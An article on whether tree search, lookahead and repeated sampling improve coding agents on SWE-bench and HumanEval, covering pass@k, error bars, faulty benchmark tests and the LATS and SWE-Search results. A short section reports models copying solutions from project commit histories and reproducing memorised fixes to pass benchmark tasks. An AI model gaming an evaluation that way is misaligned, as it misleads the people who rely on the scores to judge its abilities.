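# How much tree search, lookahead and repeated sampling improve coding agents on software benchmarks

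## How coding agents are tested and how a gain is measured

A coding agent is a language model working inside a program, the scaffold, that lets it read and edit the files of a software project and run commands. Most agents follow a simple loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and takes the next, until it submits its changes. Tree search, lookahead and repeated sampling use more computing on the same task. In tree search, the agent keeps several partial attempts and returns to the ones that look promising. In lookahead, it scores several candidate actions before executing one. In repeated sampling, it runs the whole loop many times and submits one of the results. Researchers have reported gains from all three on software benchmarks. It is harder to establish whether the gains come from the search itself or from the extra computing, and how much of them survives as the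 underlying models improve. The answers depend on details of the tests and on how researchers count successes.

### From an issue to a hidden test

Most of the experiments use SWE-bench or a benchmark derived from it. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved a reported issue, it changed the project's test files, and at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

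One of them comes from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a sound task. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code refers to a variable, `kern`, before assigning it. The agent receives this report and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The grading program then applies the agent's patch (a file listing the lines to add and remove) and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests come from the maintainers' pull request and fail on the old code. Here, a new line checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The PASS_TO_PASS tests check that the patch hasn't broken behaviour that already worked. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks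 it resolves.

In the original set, the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The maintainers' fix changes about 33 lines on average, so much of an agent's work is finding where to make the change.

### The plain loop

On the `kernS` task, an agent in a plain loop might run the failing line, search the codebase for the function, read it, change a few lines, run the failing line again and submit. Each action and its output go into the context, the text that the model reads before it chooses its next action. The agent may undo an edit that did not work, but it keeps only one version of the code at a time, and no step selects among finished patches. One complete run is called an attempt.

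The benchmark's maintainers use such a loop to compare models on equal terms. Their program, mini-SWE-agent, gives every model a bash shell (a command line) and what they describe as "just a simple ReAct agent loop", in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. According to SWE-bench's list of news, the program reached 65% on the 500-task Verified set in July 2025 with 100 lines of Python code. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original set. Claude 2 worked without a loop. A retrieval program picked some files, and the model wrote a patch in one go.

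Scaffolds can change scores greatly even when the model stays the same. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with the CodeR scaffold. A search method can therefore look impressive beside a poor loop, when a better loop would have recovered much of the difference at no extra cost. Time limits also distort comparisons. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between two scaffolds running the same model, GPT-5.4. The gap closed when the agents were given more time, so it was largely due to speed rather than ability. This matters for search because a method that explores several branches is likely to be slow.

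Scores on the same benchmark may also come from different procedures. The full Verified leaderboard mixes plain loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. Results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, according to SWE-bench, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the 500 tasks with a scaffold that changed significantly in February 2026. The safest comparison is between runs by a single group, using the same model, tasks and scaffold, with and without search.

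### The sets of tasks

Because the full set is expensive to run, Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks with more self-contained bug fixes. Several of the early search experiments used it. SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded 68.3% of them because the issue description was too vague, because the tests could reject valid solutions, or for other faults. The 500 tasks in Verified come from the remainder. Most are short. The developers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

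SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of them, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold, according to SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced longer and harder tasks. It excludes trivial edits, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Each prompt lists requirements and any class and function names that the tests depend on. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps 858 in reserve and publishes only results for the other 276, which come from private commercial code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the paper, resolved 43.6% of the public tasks with a limit of 50 turns.

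Running one task through a search can cost as much as many plain attempts, so some groups test on a subset, often of 50 tasks. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) still uses a small set, with 40 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

### Counting one attempt or many

The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent resolves when it makes one attempt at each. For several attempts the standard measure is pass@k, or coverage: the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. One could make exactly k attempts per task and look, but the result would vary a good deal from one trial to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed making a larger number n, counting the c correct ones and computing, for each task,

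pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all the groups of k attempts that one could draw from the n, and the numerator counts the groups that contain nothing but failures. The fraction is the chance of drawing only failures, and one minus it is the chance of drawing at least one success. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

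Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Using the 30% to compute 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimator also assumes the attempts are independent draws from the same model. Separate runs of a plain loop meet that condition, but branches of one search tree don't, because they share their opening steps and a mistake made before the fork affects them all. A paper that counts branches as separate attempts is therefore reporting a different measure under the same name.

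A large pass@k is of limited use to someone who wants one patch. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests that picks the best of the k samples, and a real user has no such oracle. Best@k matches the user's situation. The agent makes k attempts, a selector that cannot see the hidden tests submits one of them, and the benchmark grades that one. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) uses a more general measure, pass n@k, which allows n submissions out of k attempts and is the same as best@k when n = 1.

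The two measures stand in a simple relation. The selector can submit a correct patch only if one exists among the k, so

best@k = pass@k × (the selector's accuracy on tasks where a correct attempt exists).

This identity holds however the selector works, as long as both factors refer to the same attempts. Chen and colleagues tested their model Codex-S on 164 short Python problems. It solved 37.7% with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they submitted the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. Dividing 44.5 by 77.5 gives a selector accuracy of 57%. Choosing at random would have scored 37.7% on average, the same as a single sample, for an accuracy of 49%. The 99 additional samples therefore raised the highest achievable score by almost 40 percentage points, but the actual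 score rose by fewer than 7.

The identity separates two kinds of improvement that a single score combines. A search may find correct patches that the agent would otherwise have missed, which raises coverage, or it may come with a better patch selector, which raises the other factor. If a paper gives only best@k for the search and pass@1 for the plain loop, readers cannot tell which happened. A fair comparison would give the plain loop the same number of attempts and the same selector.

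### Three ways of stating a gain

Suppose that a plain loop resolves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and the same model with search resolves 66%. The gain is 6 percentage points, or 10% relative to the plain loop's score. The failure rate falls from 40% to 34%, a 15% reduction. All three figures are correct, and authors can choose which to report in the abstract.

The same gain in points can be a very different relative gain, or remove a very different share of failures, depending on the starting score. A rise from 20% to 26% is a relative gain of 30% and removes 7.5% of the failures. A rise from 85% to 91% is also six points, but it is a relative gain of 7% and removes 40% of the failures. A reported 30% improvement for a weak model and a reported 40% drop in failures for a strong one may therefore be equal gains in points. Readers need the starting score to convert one figure into another,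 and headlines often omit it.

The choice of measure matters most when comparing older experiments with newer ones, because base models have improved greatly since 2023. A method that always added 6 points would show a shrinking relative gain but remove a growing share of failures, even though the method had not changed. A claim that search is becoming less valuable, or more, can therefore depend entirely on whether the gain is divided by the starting score or by the failure rate. Reporting the gain in points together with the starting score avoids this problem, because the other figures can be calculated from them.

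### How much of a gain could be luck

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s (as a fraction) on n tasks as √(s(1−s)/n), and a 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A score of 75% on the 500 tasks of Verified has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the interval extends almost 4 points either side.

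| Set | Tasks | Value of one task | Standard error near 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 0.33 points | 2.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, public | 731 | 0.14 points | 1.6 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 0.33 points | 2.5 points |
| 50-task subset | 50 | 2 points | 6.1 points |

The difference between two systems' scores has its own standard error. If one system resolved 60% of 500 tasks and the other resolved 66% of a different 500, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, which puts it at the edge of what chance could produce. Search experiments usually run both systems on the same tasks, which reduces the error because tasks that are hard for both cancel out, leaving only those where the systems disagree. If the search resolves 75 tasks that the plain loop missed and fails 45 that the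 plain loop resolved, the net gain is still 30 tasks, or 6 points, but its standard error is about 2.2 points, so the gain is convincing. On a 50-task subset with the same rates of disagreement, the gain would be three tasks and the standard error nearly 7 points, larger than the gain itself.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in real data from more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models are tested on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to the standard error of one score alone. Readers can use this rule to check a paper that prints no error bars. For scores near 75%, a difference has to reach about 3.8 points on Verified, or 12 points on a set of 50 tasks, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

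Rerunning the same agent on the same tasks also changes the score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collects 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified by three models in two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's choices as predictable as possible. Attempts diverged early, often within the first few per cent of the text, and small differences grew into different strategies. The paper concludes that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

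Repeated sampling can improve results only because attempts at the same task vary, and that variation also makes a single run unreliable. If every attempt at a task ended the same way, pass@k would equal pass@1 and no selector could raise the score.

Averaging several runs removes part of this noise. In Wang's example from Verified, two versions of a model started training from the same checkpoint. With one prediction per task, the difference between their scores was 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio to 3.5. Repeated runs take much more compute with tree search than with a plain loop, and most papers on agents report a single run per task.

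### The benchmarks in 2026

Repeated runs cannot correct for faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the set, which it had helped to create. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, they found faults serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible. One task from the project pylint asks for type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a working patch that uses another name fails. A sympy task describes one bug, while its tests check the fixes for three. Epoch AI had earlier judged the error rate of Verified to be relatively low. The two views can be reconciled,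 since OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and the 82 faulty ones are about 16% of the full set.

OpenAI also found that the frontier models it tested had been trained on some of the tasks. For certain tasks, the models could reproduce the maintainers' fix or the wording of the issue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

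OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. Some tests check for details that the prompt leaves out, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

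OpenAI reports that the best score on Verified was 80.9% in February 2026. On the public part of Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months to July. If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score on Pro would be between 66% and 73%. Models scored above that range, so they must have passed some broken tasks, through tests that checked too little, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix.

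Faulty tests limit the gain that can be measured from search. A plain loop that resolves 75% of Verified fails 125 tasks. If those failures include all 82 faulty tasks, search can win only the other 43, a gain of 8.6 points rather than the 25 that the score suggests. If the model had instead passed 31 of the faulty tasks from memory, 74 sound tasks would remain, or about 15 points. The possible gain shrinks further as the base model improves. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, scores rose by over 10 points, but the two weakest of the 19 agents gained nothing. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and repairing a hard task helps only agents that can solve it.

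Such tests cause a further problem for repeated sampling. Suppose a model happens to choose the name `get_annotation` in one attempt out of ten. It then has a 65% chance of choosing that name at least once in ten independent attempts, and pass@10 will count the task as solved whenever it does. A selector that sees only the issue and the patches has no reason to prefer that name. Coverage goes up but best@k hardly changes, and the selector appears to have missed a correct patch when it was choosing among equally good ones.

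## Language agent tree search on short programming problems

Tree search for language agents became widely known through tasks much smaller than those in SWE-bench. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) adapted Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play Go, to language models that act. MCTS grows a tree of possible moves, mostly exploring branches that have scored well but occasionally returning to neglected ones. An earlier method, RAP (reasoning via planning), also combined MCTS with a language model, but the model had to predict the result of each step. In language agent tree search (LATS), the agent carries out each step and reads the real result, such as the output of a failed test.

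### The six operations

Each node in the tree is a state, made up of the task, the actions taken so far and their results. The search starts from a single node that holds only the task, then repeats six operations until the agent succeeds or the budget runs out.

1. Selection: starting at the top of the tree, the search moves at each level to the child with the highest score (by the formula below), until it reaches a node with no children.
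2. Expansion: the model proposes several next actions from that node, usually five. The scaffold executes each one, and each becomes a new child.
3. Evaluation: the model reads the actions and results so far and rates each child from 1 to 10. LATS combines this rating with a second score, which is higher for actions that the model proposed repeatedly from the same state. On code, the rating has a weight of 0.8 and the second score 0.2.
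4. Simulation: the search continues from the most promising child until the attempt ends.
5. Backpropagation: the final reward is averaged into the value of every node on the path that led to it.
6. Reflection: after a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which goes into its later prompts.

Zhou and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time and tested each version on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test in which the agent looks up facts in Wikipedia. The full method answered 63% correctly. Accuracy fell to 37% without the model's ratings and to 42% with a simple depth-first search in place of MCTS. Removing the reflections lowered accuracy by only 5 points, which could be chance on 100 questions.

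### Choosing between two branches

The selection formula is called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s)).

Here s is the child under consideration and p is its parent. V(s) is the child's value, the average reward of the attempts that passed through it. N(s) and N(p) count the visits to the child and the parent, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is large for a child the search has rarely visited, and the weight w, which LATS sets to 1, controls how much this term counts.

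Suppose the search has visited a parent node eight times. Six visits went to branch A, which has a value of 0.75, and two to branch B, which has a value of 0.50. Branch A scores 0.75 + √(2.08/6), or 1.34, and branch B scores 0.50 + √(2.08/2), or 1.52. The search picks B despite its lower value, because that value is less certain after only two visits. If the new visit brings a reward of only 0.25, B's value drops to 0.42 and its score to 1.27, while A's score rises slightly to 1.36, so the search returns to A.

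With w at 0.5, the search would have stayed with A from the start. On HotPotQA, that setting lowered the score from 63% to 55%, while raising w to 2 made no difference. Researchers who later applied tree search to GitHub issues changed the formula to suit longer tasks.

### Why short functions suit the method

To continue from an earlier node, the scaffold has to put the agent back in the state it was in. This is easy on HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S. Each problem gives a function's name, its arguments and a short description, and the model writes the body. The state is just the text of the description, the programs written so far and their test results, so the scaffold can return to any node by pasting that text back into the prompt. Running a small function on a few inputs leaves nothing to undo. In a real codebase, an agent's commands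 edit files, install packages and start processes, and the scaffold must reverse those changes too. Zhou and colleagues list the need to revert to earlier states as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the amount of computation it needs.

Short functions also simplify the tree. Each action is a complete program, so a child node is a new attempt at the whole function, written after the model has read the parent's test results. LATS skips the simulation step because the program is already complete. With eight iterations and five programs per expansion, it can write about 40 programs for each problem. It then submits the one with the highest value, which the benchmark grades on the hidden tests.

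The paper labels the resulting score pass@1, since only one program is submitted. It is really a best@k score with k at about 40.

### Tests that the model writes itself

LATS guides its search with tests that the model writes from the problem description, because using the hidden tests would give the agent the answers. Each test is a one-line check, such as whether `add(1, 2)` equals 3. LATS uses up to six per problem with GPT-3.5 and four with GPT-4. A program's reward is the share of these tests it passes, so passing three out of four earns 0.75.

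Since the same model writes the tests and the program, it can misread the description in the same way twice. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) measured how often self-written tests mislead in *Reflexion*. Their method also runs such tests and reflects on failures, but it repeatedly revises one program instead of searching a tree. Of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems. Of those that failed the tests, about 40% were actually correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0% but lowered its score on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%.

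Poor tests are still better than none. On 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with Reflexion. When it reflected without running any tests, it solved 52%, because it kept editing code that was already correct. The 68% and 52% results each differ from the one-attempt result by only four problems.

When the reward comes only from tests, a wrong program that passes all of them scores as well as a correct one, and more searching does not fix this. Later methods for short problems therefore try to improve the reward. *RethinkMCTS* (2024) adds the model's own judgement to the tests supplied with a problem, because those tests may not be enough. *AdverMCTS* (2026) runs a second tree search alongside the first to find tests on which the candidate programs give different outputs.

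### The published scores

Zhou and colleagues compared LATS with several other ways of using the same models. Plain prompting produces a single program. ReAct is the plain loop. Tree of Thoughts and RAP search over lines of reasoning but get no feedback from running the code. The MBPP scores come from a random subset of 397 problems. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | MBPP, GPT-3.5 | HumanEval, GPT-4 |
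|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting (with step-by-step reasoning for GPT-3.5) | 46.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 |
| ReAct | 56.9 | 67.0 | not given |
| Tree of Thoughts | 54.4 | 65.8 | not given |
| RAP | 63.1 | 71.4 | not given |
| Reflexion | 68.1 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| LATS, 8 iterations of 5 programs | 83.8 | 81.1 | 92.7 |

Reflexion is the best method without a tree in every column. With GPT-3.5, LATS leads it by 15.7 points on HumanEval and 11.1 on MBPP. With GPT-4, the lead on HumanEval is 1.7 points, or about three problems, which is less than one standard error. Some narrowing was unavoidable, since Reflexion with GPT-4 left only 9 points to gain, but the lead also shrinks relative to the room left. On HumanEval, LATS fails 49% fewer problems than Reflexion with GPT-3.5 and 19% fewer with GPT-4. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

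The GPT-4 scores for plain prompting and Reflexion are identical to those Shinn and colleagues had published, so the closest comparison in the table appears to be between experiments run by two different groups. Shinn and colleagues also left out three of the 164 problems.

Zhou and colleagues didn't run the control that would isolate the effect of the tree on either code benchmark. In that control, the plain model would write 40 programs and the same self-written tests would be used to pick one. They did run a similar comparison on HotPotQA, where the best of 250 ReAct attempts scored 42% and LATS scored 63% with 50 attempts and five candidate actions at each step. This is good evidence that search helps on that task, but the environment told the agent whether its answer was correct, and coding agents can't count on that feedback.

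### An independent rerun

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran LATS on HumanEval alongside some much simpler methods. One of these, retry, asks the model for up to five programs, stopping when one passes the example tests in the problem description. Another, warming, does the same but raises the temperature along the way so that later programs differ more. The scores below are averages over five runs with the model versions available in April 2024. The costs are for all 164 problems.

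| Method | GPT-3.5 | Cost | GPT-4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | not run | | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | not run | | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | not run | | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 80.4% | $9.49 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

With GPT-3.5, LATS scored 6.5 points higher than a single attempt. With GPT-4, it scored 1.6 points lower and cost about 70 times as much. Its five GPT-4 runs ranged from 82.3% to 91.5%, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. Warming scored higher than LATS at less than a fiftieth of the cost. Single attempts by GPT-4 also scored higher than LATS with GPT-3.5, and cost $1.93 rather than $9.49.

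The rerun does not match the original exactly. After corresponding with Zhou's group, Kapoor and colleagues set LATS to write three programs per expansion rather than five, which cut the total from about 40 to 24. They also used newer models, which might have been trained on more of the problems. To check this, they repeated the experiment with versions from June 2023 and found much the same pattern. With GPT-3.5, LATS scored 77.4% and a single attempt scored 75.2%. With GPT-4, LATS scored 83.5% and a single attempt scored 86.5%.

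In that check, a single attempt by the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved 75.2% of the problems, while Zhou and colleagues reported 46.9% for plain prompting and 68.1% for Reflexion. A different prompt or an earlier version of the model could explain the gap. Either way, much of the 37-point gain over plain prompting in the original table depends on a low baseline.

Kapoor and colleagues also found errors in how LATS was first graded. The evaluation left out four problems and checked some programs against only part of the hidden tests, which by itself raised the score by about 3 points. The LATS paper originally reported 94.4% with GPT-4, and the version published in 2024 reports 92.7% on all 164 problems.

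### What HumanEval leaves out

These scores are out of date. By April 2024, GPT-4 could solve 89.6% of HumanEval in a single attempt, leaving about 17 problems unsolved. Models have improved greatly since then, and HumanEval has long had too few unsolved problems to distinguish one method from another.

Search has more room to improve results on harder short problems. *Seed-CTS* (2024) applied MCTS to competition programming, with a tree that branches between tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. With this search, the open model Qwen2.5-32B solved 35.1% of the problems, close to the 36.6% that OpenAI's o1-mini solved, but o1-mini had only one attempt at each problem. The 32B model with 16 rollouts also beat the pass@100 of both GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which is stronger evidence for the search because those models had many attempts too.

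Kapoor and colleagues suggest that methods like LATS might be more useful on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. HumanEval results are little help in judging this, because the problems have no repository, so the agent never has to find the right file, reproduce a bug or avoid breaking other code. The closest task in the LATS paper is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches, clicks through pages and buys an item. On 50 shopping requests with GPT-3.5, LATS met every requirement in 38% of cases, compared with 32% for the best of 30 ReAct attempts, a difference of three requests. The gap was much larger when partial credit was counted, with average scores of 75.9 for LATS and 59.1 for ReAct.

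On HumanEval, LATS could run its tests at every node, because every node held a finished program. An agent in a repository may take dozens of actions before it has a patch worth testing. Until then, the search has to rely on the model's own rating of unfinished work.

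## Monte Carlo tree search on GitHub issues: SWE-Search

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to the GitHub issues in SWE-bench. The system builds on Moatless Tools, an open-source coding agent that Örwall started. With each of five language models, it resolved more of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite than the same agent did without search. The abstract gives the average improvement as 23%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper calculates it in an unusual way, the search used far more compute than the plain loop, and the system adds a tree, a critic and a patch selector at once.

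### A tree of repository states

To return to an earlier node, the search has to restore the files as they were at that node. SWE-Search therefore stores repository states in a tree modelled on git. Each edit creates a new version and leaves the earlier one intact, so the search can continue from any version.

An action agent does the programming. At each node it takes one step, such as searching for code, planning a change or editing a file, and the result becomes a new node. The original Moatless agent had to take these steps in a fixed order, so a plan always led to an edit. Antoniades and colleagues let it go from planning to any other kind of step, so it can search again if it finds that it has the wrong file. The agent may also run the repository's existing tests and write new ones. It never sees the hidden FAIL_TO_PASS tests, and the creators of SWE-bench confirmed that the rules allow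 running the other tests.

Each iteration of the search adds a single step, whereas an iteration of LATS on HumanEval added up to five complete programs. The first version of *SWE-Search* (2024) limits the search to 100 iterations per task and three expansions per node, although the later version's settings table lists a maximum of five children. Either way, the tree is small compared with those of board-game programs, which run MCTS for thousands of iterations.

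### Scoring unfinished work

To rate unfinished work, the search uses a value agent, which is another call to the language model. It reads every state and action on the path so far and returns two things:

(v, ε) = V(current state and action, all earlier states and actions).

The number v estimates how useful the latest step was, and the search uses it to choose which node to explore next. The text ε explains the number. If the search later returns to the parent node to try a different step, the action agent reads this explanation first. SWE-Search calls this hindsight feedback and reports that, without it, the agent often took very similar actions on its second visit to a node.

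The value agent initially misjudged some kinds of steps. In one case, the action agent's search found the right file, but the value agent gave it a low score because it didn't recognise what the search was for. Writing separate instructions for searching, planning and editing fixed this. *Inference-Time Scaling of Software Agents Via Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025), a talk about the system, summarises these instructions. All three require a score from −100 to 100. For a search, the value agent considers whether the request was relevant and specific. For a plan, it looks for mistakes and repetition. For an edit, it checks the code and its test coverage, and deducts points for missing tests.

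### A selection rule with depth terms

SWE-Search chooses the next node by a formula, without asking a language model. It takes the UCT rule that LATS uses and adds two terms that depend on depth:

UCT(s, a) = V(s, a) + C × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α × e^(−β(d−1)) − γ × √d.

Here s is a state, a is an action taken from it, and d is the depth of the node in the tree. V and N are again the value and number of visits. The constants C, α, β and γ set the weight of each part. The third term is a bonus for nodes near the top of the tree, and it shrinks quickly with depth. The fourth is a penalty that grows with depth, but more and more slowly. It increases as much from depth 1 to 4 as from depth 4 to 9.

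With illustrative values of α = 10, β = 0.5 and γ = 2, which are not the paper's, a node at depth 2 gets a bonus of 6.1 and a penalty of 2.8, while a node at depth 10 gets a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty of 6.3. If the visit counts are the same, the deeper node needs a value about 9.5 higher to be selected. The search therefore tends to return to early decisions, such as which file to change, instead of trying another variation on the last edit. A separate rule abandons a node after several low scores in a row.

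SWE-Search justifies the two terms by analogy with human engineers, who consider many approaches at first and then settle on one. The analogy is a reason to try the rule, but not evidence that it works better than plain UCT. LATS was sensitive to its exploration weight on HotPotQA, so the choice of constants could matter here too.

### How a critique reopened a finished attempt

The paper's main example is Qwen2.5-72B working on sympy-15678, a task from the sympy library. The action agent edited the code, ran some tests, saw them pass and declared the task finished. A plain agent loop would have submitted this patch and failed, because the patch did not resolve the issue.

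The patch was wrong, but the value agent could not tell because it had no access to the hidden tests. It still gave the finished attempt a low score because the action agent's tests left out some possible corner cases. The search went back to the parent node, and this time the action agent had the value agent's critique as input when choosing its step. It wrote new tests for the missing cases. These failed, so it kept editing until the patch resolved the issue.

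The critique helped most in this example. The agent needed to learn that its tests were incomplete, and a reviewer at the end of a plain loop, with no tree, could have told it that. The tree let the agent return cleanly to an earlier state, which is more valuable when the first edits are a mistake that the agent would otherwise build on. The talk has an example closer to that case, in which an agent keeps running incorrect tests until the value agent detects the problem and the search restarts from an earlier node.

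*SWE-Search* reports that this cycle of criticism and revision was often decisive in tasks that only the search resolved, but gives no count.

### A debate over the final patches

A search can produce several finished patches, but SWE-Search has to submit one. It passes up to five of them to a component called the discriminator, where several copies of a language model generate arguments about which patch best resolves the issue. A language model acting as judge then selects one patch based on those arguments.

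One alternative to the debate is to submit the patch whose path has the highest average value. When at least one patch was correct, this method picked a correct one 73% of the time on average across the five models, compared with 84% for the debate. The debate did better for every model except GPT-4o-mini. Both percentages may overstate how well the methods choose, because they may include searches that produced only one patch or only correct patches, where any method would have been right.

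Antoniades and colleagues say in the talk that they didn't use a majority vote, which is common on mathematics problems, because it works only when the model is more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong one. On these tasks, the right answer was usually much less likely.

The talk also shows part of a debate about an issue in which two functions, `fit_predict` and `predict`, return different results when the setting `n_init` is greater than 1. The agents considered patches 9, 11 and 15 and chose 15, mainly because its comments were clearer. Comments have no effect on the hidden tests, though a maintainer might well prefer that patch.

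### The results on SWE-bench Lite

The baseline is the modified Moatless agent, run once per task in a plain loop. The first two columns of scores below and the last column are from the paper. The other two are recalculated from the printed scores.

| Model | Plain loop | SWE-Search | Gain in points | Gain relative to plain loop | Gain as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 | 21% | 17% |
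| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 4.0 | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 6.7 | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 | 29% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 4.1 | 30% | 23% |
| Mean | 17.3% | 22.3% | 5.0 | 30% | 23% |

The percentage improvements reported in SWE-Search are each gain divided by the score after the search. For GPT-4o, 5.3 divided by 31.0 is 17%. The usual method, dividing by the starting score, gives 21% for GPT-4o and about 30% on average, so the reported percentages understate the improvement. The average gain is 5 points, or about 15 more tasks out of 300. The search removed roughly 6% of the plain agent's failures.

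GPT-4o has the smallest relative gain but the second-largest gain in points, so these results do not show that search helps weaker models more.

By Wang's rule, the standard error of each gain is between 2.2 and 2.7 points. Four of the five gains are about twice their standard error, which is only just enough to rule out chance, and Qwen's is clearly larger. Together the five gains are stronger evidence, since every model improved by a similar amount, but they are not independent because they share the same tasks and scaffold.

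The authors point out that Qwen with search scored 24.7%, higher than GPT-4o in the original Moatless agent, at 24.3%. The difference is one task. GPT-4o in the modified plain loop scored higher still, at 25.7%.

The paper also gives two scores for Llama, 17.7% in the main results table and 21.0% in a figure that lists coverage. The lower score is probably right, because it matches the printed gain of 23% and appears in another table. The 21.0% may be a copying error, since DeepSeek's score in the row above is also 21.0%. If 21.0% were correct, Llama's gain would be 7.4 points and the average gain for the five models would rise from 5.0 to 5.6 points.

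### What a correct choice could have added

*SWE-Search* also reports pass@5 for the search. Dividing the submitted score by this figure gives the selector's accuracy.

| Model | Submitted patch | Pass@5 | Implied selector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 34.0% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 22.3% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 25.7% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 21.0% | 23.3% | 90% |
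| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.7% | 22.3% | 79% |

The average of the last column is 87%, reasonably close to the 84% that SWE-Search reports for the debate. A perfect selector would have raised the average score by only another 3 points. With Qwen, that would have meant three more solved tasks.

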